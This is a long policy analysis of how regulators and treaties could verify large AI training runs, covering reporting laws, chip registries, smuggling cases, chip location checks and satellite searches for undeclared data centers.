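The finding is about missing summaries, and a company that fails to publish one may still notify the Commission of a large run. But it shows that a legal duty alone does not produce a complete set of declarations, even from companies whose products are on sale. The researchers could find the gaps because they could compare the summaries with an independent list, the models that companies had released.

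The threshold may also change. The Commission has made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to an internal note summarized in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the threshold rose tenfold, a new run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer belong in the registry, so its absence would not be a sign of concealment. A claim that the registry is complete therefore also needs to state the date to which it applies.

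### How an omission can come to light

A large training run involves many people, and one of them may report it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who disclose a violation or a serious danger to the public, but it protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who only keeps the chips running could know about a secret run without being protected. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. In the EU, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. These companies may notice that a developer has not documented a model they bought, but they have no way to report a model that nobody sold them.

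A developer that rents chips also leaves records with the cloud provider. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order a year later.

Such records could be quite informative, because a provider can estimate a customer's largest possible training run from the bill alone. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days and runs them at 40% of top speed gets about 10^25 FLOP. The provider can flag that customer as possibly above the EU threshold without seeing the customer's data. It would also flag customers who did something other than training, so an investigator would still have to ask what the chips were used for.

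A customer can defeat this check by renting a third of the chips from each of three providers, perhaps through companies with different names. Each bill would stay well under the threshold, and only an authority that pooled the providers' records and knew who owned the companies could add them up. Connecting chips across providers slows training, but the customer could instead train in stages, moving the weights from one provider to the next. Companies with their own data centers, including several of the largest developers, have no cloud provider to keep records on them.

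The third source of evidence is the released model itself. For example, anyone who downloads the weights of the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, can count about 405 billion parameters, and Meta stated that it trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the figure Meta published. Outsiders could have calculated this total even if Meta had not published it.

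Most leading developers publish neither number. Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its speed and price, or compare its test scores with those of models whose training is better documented. They may also learn how many chips the developer used and for how long. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Such a list could serve as a rough independent count of the models that should have been reported, after allowing for those that are not on the EU market and for older models, which have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

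These estimates can be too imprecise to settle cases near the threshold. If an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true figure could be anything from 2.7 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25, so the developer may or may not have broken the law. The usual formula also leaves out some of the computation used when a model learns from its own attempts at problems, and developers seldom publish how much this took. An estimate is therefore most useful as a reason for the authority to ask the developer a formal question.

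### Models that stay inside a company

Methods that estimate training compute from a released model don't work on a model the company never releases, because outsiders have no weights to count, no price or speed to measure and no test scores to compare. The company can use the unreleased model to produce training data for a smaller one that it releases. Anyone who estimated the smaller model's training compute would get a reasonable figure for that model and have no reason to suspect that the larger one exists.

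The only remaining evidence is the total number of chips. Suppose outsiders know that a company has the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. In a year, at 40% of top speed, these can perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If training the models it released that year took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the remaining computation is enough for 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Most of it probably went into serving customers and running small experiments, but outsiders can't confirm this, because a company would do both whether or not it had a secret model.

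An internal model may also fall outside the EU's notification duty. The European Commission says the rules apply to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever the developers are based. According to a recital of the Act, a model used only for internal processes does not count as being on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. California's summaries of internal risk are the main exception among the laws in force, and they rely on the developer's own account.

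### The case for asking known companies

These laws may still work well for the companies they were written for. A run above 10^25 FLOP takes thousands of chips, so only a limited number of companies can afford one, and officials know most of their names. Such a company has investors, customers and many employees, and would risk a lot by skipping a notification that takes a few days to prepare.

Larger penalties give developers more reason to report. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Even if that company saw only a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine could be as high as €60 million. The European Commission can also order it to withdraw the model from the market. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At the same 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most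 $100,000 per violation, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue would hardly notice. California therefore has to rely mainly on the threat to the company's reputation to deter violations.

Hiding a training run becomes riskier still if a regulator asks about it directly. Under the EU rules, according to Mondaq, each formal request to the developer of a general-purpose model must warn that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine. If the Commission asked a developer to list every model it had trained above the threshold for the EU market, leaving one out would make the answer incomplete. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An executive might be much less willing to sign a false list than to let a reporting deadline pass.

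This approach suits the regulators' small staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argues in the article that an office this small should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. This is probably the best use of the staff's time, though it leaves few people to look for a developer that nobody has heard of.

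The argument depends heavily on how little these laws require. A developer that notifies the Commission takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, but can continue training and selling it. Hiding the run would save the company only some paperwork and testing. If the law prohibited runs above a certain size, hiding one might give the company a large lead over competitors, and the same fine and chance of discovery could easily be too small to deter it. A good compliance record under a reporting law would therefore be weak evidence that companies would obey a ban.

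### Who the laws do not reach

Governments are the most important group these laws don't cover. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A state law in California or New York can't compel the Pentagon or a foreign army to report what it trains. Yet a treaty limiting AI would have to cover government programs, because governments could have both the chips and a reason to train in secret.

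Young companies can also escape the fuller duties. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model above 10^26 FLOP while earning little or no revenue, which would keep it below the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. SB 53 would still give it some lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but would not require it to publish a safety framework or provide summaries of internal risk.

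The EU can enforce its rules on foreign developers only to the extent that they want access to its market. The Dublin researchers found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies had recently released models. The news site Arab48 reported that the AI Office's requests in August also went to Chinese companies. If one of them doesn't answer, the Commission can fine it or order its model off the European market. Neither measure has much effect on weights that people have already downloaded, and a developer with no business in Europe has little reason to pay a fine.

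The laws also do little about people who have decided to break them. A reporting requirement would not deter a criminal group or a company working secretly for a foreign government, and neither has a reputation to protect. Such a developer would try to avoid leaving the evidence that exposes ordinary developers, by buying chips instead of renting them, employing few people and releasing nothing. An authority would have to start by looking for the chips.

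## Counting AI chips from the factory to the registry

Looking for chips is easier with a count from the few factories that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, and seven of them include a registry of where chips are.

### Where a count could take place

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, the small rectangles that do the arithmetic. Large models also need very fast memory, which comes in stacks, so a packaging plant mounts the dies and the memory stacks together on one base. Koopmanschap and Barten list the few companies that can do each step:

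| Step | Companies | What inspectors could count | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML only | Machines, and where they stand | How many chips each machine makes |
| Fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Wafers and dies | How many dies really failed testing |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks | How many are in storage |
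| Packaging | TSMC, for most leading AI chips | Finished chips, one by one | Where the chips go next |

The packaging plant is probably the best place to open a registry entry, because the finished chip first exists there. The earlier counts are useful as cross-checks. Suppose a chip needs eight memory stacks and the memory companies delivered 8.8 million for it, enough for 1.1 million chips. If the designer reports only 1 million chips, someone has to explain the other 800,000 stacks. Some will have broken during assembly, but an inspector would want to see them, because reporting working parts as scrap is an obvious way to keep chips out of the registry.

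Outsiders already do a rough version of this. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimating how many parts the chips reported as sold would have required, then comparing that with estimates of how many parts the industry supplied. An authority with access to the factories' records could make the same comparison much more precisely.

A chipmaker can count its chips correctly and still be wrong about who receives them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's totals would have included those chips, but under other customers' names.

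### The balance with real figures

Koopmanschap and Barten took their count of 20.2 million leading AI chips from Epoch AI's data, in which 15.7 million of the chips are traced to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, whom Epoch AI treats as a single group, and 3.36 million belong to other owners.

The figures given in "chips" are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, or about 1.1 million.

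For newer chips, the number of chips differs greatly from the number of H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts these as 2 million H100-equivalents. A registry needs the chip count because it lists objects, but an inspector needs the H100-equivalents to judge what a set of missing chips could do.

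Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. At 40% utilization, a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. That number of chips is an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A real one would probably be much smaller, because the missing chips may not all be held by the same group.

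Even the upper limit is uncertain, because a remainder of a million is 5% of the total and outsiders don't know the total to within 5%. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the remainder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. So the public figures can't show whether a million chips are missing. Factory records might show this, if a government could require the companies to hand them over.

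The figures are also for the end of 2025 and go out of date quickly. Epoch AI has since reported that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total would be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the same 5% would be 2.5 million.

### Why an owner's name is not a location

Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nobody has matched 15.7 million H100-equivalents to serial numbers, let alone buildings. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers about 15% of the world total, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

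Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives several reasons why the name on a sales record may not show who owns the chips, where they are, or who uses them. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that builds servers to sell. An American company may put its chips in a data center abroad. Several investors may own a cluster jointly. The owner is often not the user. OpenAI, for example, has mostly rented its chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

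Customs records track chips by destination instead of owner. Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The 10% figure is nearly double China's share in the ownership data. The two estimates cover different periods and measure different things, so the gap isn't an estimate of smuggling. But a registry would have to locate individual machines, and these estimates differ widely even for a whole country.

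### Export controls as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Enforcing the restrictions means tracking chips after they are sold, while some buyers try to hide them. A registry would require the same tracking, so four years of enforcement give some idea of how hard it would be.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese customers. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. About 50,000 chips were unaccounted for, even though Megaspeed's purchases were on record.

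Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't published how many it found there. Nvidia also told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year after the audit, outsiders still can't tell whether the 50,000 chips were in China or in a warehouse the first auditors missed.

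Sellers can also deceive auditors who do visit. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others in a scheme that sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and say at least $510 million worth went on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that the defendants allegedly showed auditors substitute servers and moved identification labels between machines. If this is true, an inspector reading serial numbers off the labels would have found nothing wrong.

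A plausibility check would have worked better here. Grunewald notes that the servers reportedly sold to OBON, a Bangkok firm in the same case, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. Before servers leave the factory, an authority could ask the buyer which data center has the capacity to run them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that Huang blamed a very complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centers and cloud providers. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang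 acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang attributes the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". He also said that Nvidia had complied with export law. He said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but had stopped selling to it after Megaspeed blocked some inspections.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

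The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the figure to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that known cases make up between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

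The other calculation starts with dealers in China, who sell smuggled chips fairly openly. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells, about 200 to 12,000 a year. With an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips for themselves, the total is about 700,000 chips.

The two results agree well, but both ranges are so wide that some overlap was almost inevitable. The most important input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's figure for it is mostly a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A registry would face the same difficulty, because investigators don't know how many smugglers they missed.

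Other estimates are similar. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security put the number for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These figures only weakly confirm Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the Center's study and the ChinaTalk figure builds on the Center's.

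The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware divides this figure by each chip's rated power to get as many as 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 2.1 million of the older H200. But a data center draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, so if SemiAnalysis counted the power of whole facilities, the number of chips would be about half as large.

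Records of individual shipments reveal far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, and the Supermicro case alone involves nearly 200 times as much.

Epoch AI's Chinese total leaves out the smuggled chips, so its ownership figures must include them under other owners, probably mostly among the 3.36 million belonging to "everyone else". If that category includes all of them, about a fifth of it is in China.

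The weights of released models can also provide evidence of which chips trained them. The nonprofit Unemployment Labs recently examined the weights of Chinese models for traces of the random numbers that training starts from, which depend slightly on the type of chip. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that six models from four companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not sell to China. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But it can't show where the chips were, and Chinese companies have generally been able to rent Blackwell chips legally in Malaysia.

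The poor record of export controls doesn't prove that a registry would fail. The controls rely on paperwork and occasional visits, and the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* notes that a single American export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia. A government that recorded every chip at the factory and could check each one remotely would be much better equipped to track them.

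### Checking a chip's location by the speed of light

Modern AI chips can prove their identity. Each contains a secret key, a long number that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't forge one. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how to turn this into a test of location:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
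2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is no more than 450 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

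A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean either a distant chip or a bad connection. The random number prevents the smuggler from preparing a reply in advance.

The true distance is usually well below the limit because signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take indirect routes, and the chip takes time to sign. Using several landmarks narrows the possible area to where their circles overlap, but a timing uncertainty of one or two milliseconds still leaves the location uncertain by 150 to 300 km. This is usually precise enough to identify the country, but not the building. Near a border, even the country may be unclear. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from China.

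The method fails if someone extracts the secret key. A cheap computer in Singapore could then sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen, and the response times would indicate that the chip was in Singapore. Extracting a key from one chip may take a well-equipped laboratory, which would have to repeat the work for each chip if every chip has its own key. A design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would be much worse, because the landmarks would keep receiving correct signatures and nobody would have a reason to check.

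By itself, this test only checks entries already in the registry. To find chips missing from it, the authority also needs the factory's list of every chip made, so that it can investigate the ones that don't answer. Many will have innocent explanations, since a chip can't reply from a shipping container, a storeroom or a military network with no outside connection. If an authority follows a million chips and 3% are silent on an ordinary day, a smuggler's 5,000 are among 30,000 silent chips. Most of the others should start answering within a few months, so the date of each chip's last reply would help narrow the list.

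IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using the delay test first, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner could stage it or generate it with AI.

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports which chips a data center has and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips than that. Three days before CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence.

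### Licenses that run out

An authority can use location checks to learn that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working. Under a licensing scheme, each chip would need a valid license, signed by an authority and issued for that chip alone. When the license expired, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new one. The owner could load the license from a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

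Under such a system, an unregistered chip would get no license renewals, so the authority wouldn't have to find it to disable it. But a stolen chip would still work until its current license expired. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would take 29 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so a thief could just about finish one with monthly licenses, but only about a quarter of one with weekly licenses.

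Licensing depends even more than location checks do on the chip's security. An owner who could replace the license-checking software or set back the chip's clock could run the chip indefinitely. Licensing also gives the issuer the power to switch off other people's data centers, and a foreign government might reasonably refuse to let the United States have that power.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, has promoted the idea for some time. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in May 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans to introduce a licensing bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

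### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a less ambitious bill that Foster co-sponsors, is close to becoming law. Introduced in May 2025, it would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Companies would have to tell the government if they learned that chips were not where they were supposed to be.

Supporters have attached the measure to the annual defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, approved it on December 3, 2026, shortly before Huang's hearing, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has yet to pass this year's defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher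 China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least for checking which country a chip is in.

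Cost seems to be a minor obstacle. Infobae reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that signals from the chips were the cheapest of the permitted methods.

The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Nvidia's stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. The clause answers the fear of a remote shutdown, but it doesn't show that the location feature would be free of bugs. Still, a feature that only signs a number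 and sends it back gives attackers less to exploit than one that can disable the chip.

The signed reply reveals which chip answered and roughly where it is, but nothing about the customer's data or what the chip is computing. A database of millions of replies would be more sensitive because it would show how much computing power each company has in each country, which competitors and foreign spies would like to know. An authority could limit the damage by keeping only the country and date of each reply.

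As a registry, the Act would have large gaps. It applies to exports, but Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power is in the United States. It also lets companies choose their method. A draft from the House Rules Committee accepts on-site audits or, from American companies that keep control of their chips, periodic certificates that every chip is accounted for. Such a certificate is another declaration by the owner, without an independent count to confirm it.

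### Chips outside the count

China makes its own AI chips, and foreign inspectors have no access to the factories. Production is small for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. A treaty that included China could place inspectors in its factories. Without such a treaty, other governments would have to estimate production from the supply of memory and chipmaking machines, though Huawei has also used stockpiled and smuggled memory.

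Consumer graphics processors are hard to register because ordinary people own millions of them. The more powerful ones can also run AI models. According to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*, the Chip Security Act's export categories extend to Nvidia's RTX 4090, a processor for video games. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer processors out of their analysis. A registry that included them would have to track sales of used computers between gamers, but if it left them out, verifiers would need some other reason to believe that nobody had assembled several thousand.

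The largest group is the chips that companies sold before any registry existed. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, the chips in use today would make up 38% of it after one year and 15% after two. Their number would fall much more slowly, since AI chips generally last several years, and a cluster that can finish a forbidden run today could still finish it when it is a tiny part of the world's total. A count at the factory would miss these chips, so finding the undeclared ones means searching for the buildings that house them.

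## Searching for undeclared data centers

A large AI data center uses as much electricity as a town and turns nearly all of it into heat, so its owner can hardly run it without outward signs. The best public evidence of how easily outsiders can find these data centers comes from Epoch AI, which maps them using satellite images, official documents and news reports. Few of the owners on its map were trying to hide, so secret sites would be harder to find.

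### How Epoch AI finds a data center

The search usually starts with written sources. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch's staff first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

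A data center can look much like a warehouse or factory from above. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or along the walls, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Permits contain much of the information missing from the pictures. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the generators and the power of each. The application may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Companies publish some figures themselves. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building could draw, from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), and settled on 147 MW.

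Often no document gives the power, and Epoch AI has to work it out from the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, calls cooling "a very useful clue" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The coolers have to be large enough to remove the heat from the computers, so

power of the computers = number of cooling units × capacity of each / overhead

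The overhead is a little more than 1, because the coolers also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For example, one Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The capacity calculated from the cooling water flow in a permit document is about 212 MW.

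The method is usually less exact than this. Epoch AI's model produced estimates between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but the staff had tuned the model partly on those same figures. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

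To estimate computing capacity from power, an analyst also has to know or guess which chips a data center uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of computing equipment and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong chips could therefore be off by a factor of about 2.5.

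### Why the map held only 15% of the chips

When Epoch AI published the map in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites. They held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI had examined only those 13 sites and had not searched for every data center, so the 15% is not a detection rate. By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3 the share was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

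The 46% isn't a detection rate either, because Epoch AI mostly works through the largest sites first, has concentrated on the United States, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Much of the remaining 54% is probably in buildings whose owners would readily confirm that they exist.

For a treaty, the map's more serious gap is in its coverage of small data centers. The 96 sites on the map in late November averaged about 157 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW are missing and that together they could hold a lot of computing power. It also says its method handles some large sites badly, such as Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

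Finding a building doesn't always reveal who owns the chips in it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents "possibly owned and used by ByteDance." An authority comparing the map with a registry could match the site by its coordinates, but if the site was missing from the registry, the authority might not know which company to ask.

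### What satellite pictures are good for

Satellite images are much better for tracking construction at a known site than for finding unknown sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two reasons: fresh high-resolution images are harder to get than old ones, and a finished data center changes little from month to month.

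The report follows a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame probably wasn't near completion until August. So outsiders could use ordinary commercial images to correct a company's account of a site, once they knew where it was.

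Pictures can also expose a violation at a declared site. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its first Colossus data center. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35, and after public complaints the company began removing the extra ones. Someone had chartered the flight to inspect the site, so they already had a reason to look.

Searching a whole country this way would be expensive for a private group but affordable for a government. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, one set covering a country the size of China would cost about $140 million. Inspectors would want several sets from different dates, because land clearing and half-built halls are easier to recognize than a finished roof. Archived images can show construction that was finished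 before a treaty began, and the builder can't remove that evidence from images other people already have. The American pictures of the buried floor in North Korea were useful for the same reason.

Some satellites record heat instead of visible light. A data center's chips run day and night, so the building may stay within a narrow range of temperatures while nearby buildings warm and cool. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both kinds of satellite as usable within a year. But it says visible-light images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and that other industrial buildings may look similar.

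### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three subproblems:

- **Preventing escape:** stopping monitored data centers from breaking the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centers.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that are outside the monitored data centers.

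Lowering a treaty's size limit makes it more expensive to monitor known chips, track new ones and detect hidden capacity, because more owners could then break the limit. Methods for the first two would mostly keep working, since inspectors can watch a small registered cluster as closely as a large one. Detecting hidden capacity also gets harder, because a small site gives off weaker signs and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

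The subproblems also affect one another. If an authority could track every new chip from the factory, it would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Otherwise hidden sites could keep growing, and the authority would have to keep searching.

The table gives the approximate signs at each size. The entries for the three smaller sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Steady power | Visible cooling | What else looks like it |
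|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large arrays of coolers | Other large data centers, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | Almost any business |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container, with the kind of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a sharper picture of an ordinary air conditioner doesn't help much, and a government can keep foreign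 aircraft out of its airspace.

In *Data Center Classifier* (2025), Joshua Clymer tested how well a program could recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four below 10 MW, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

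This fits the table, but the sample is too small to show at what size recognition starts to fail. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 MW, so the result doesn't show what happens between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites above 10 MW the sample included. If there were 20, a program that normally misses one in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

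A program that searched a whole country would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, it would raise 10,000 false alarms for every million of them, and somebody would have to check each one by other means.

### What could stay hidden

Clymer's program didn't have to find disguised data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a data center of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively hides it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

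Even 10,000 H100s, the low end of that range, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 290 days at 40% utilization. A hidden site near the limit of what satellites can pick out could therefore train a model above the threshold in California's law in less than a year.

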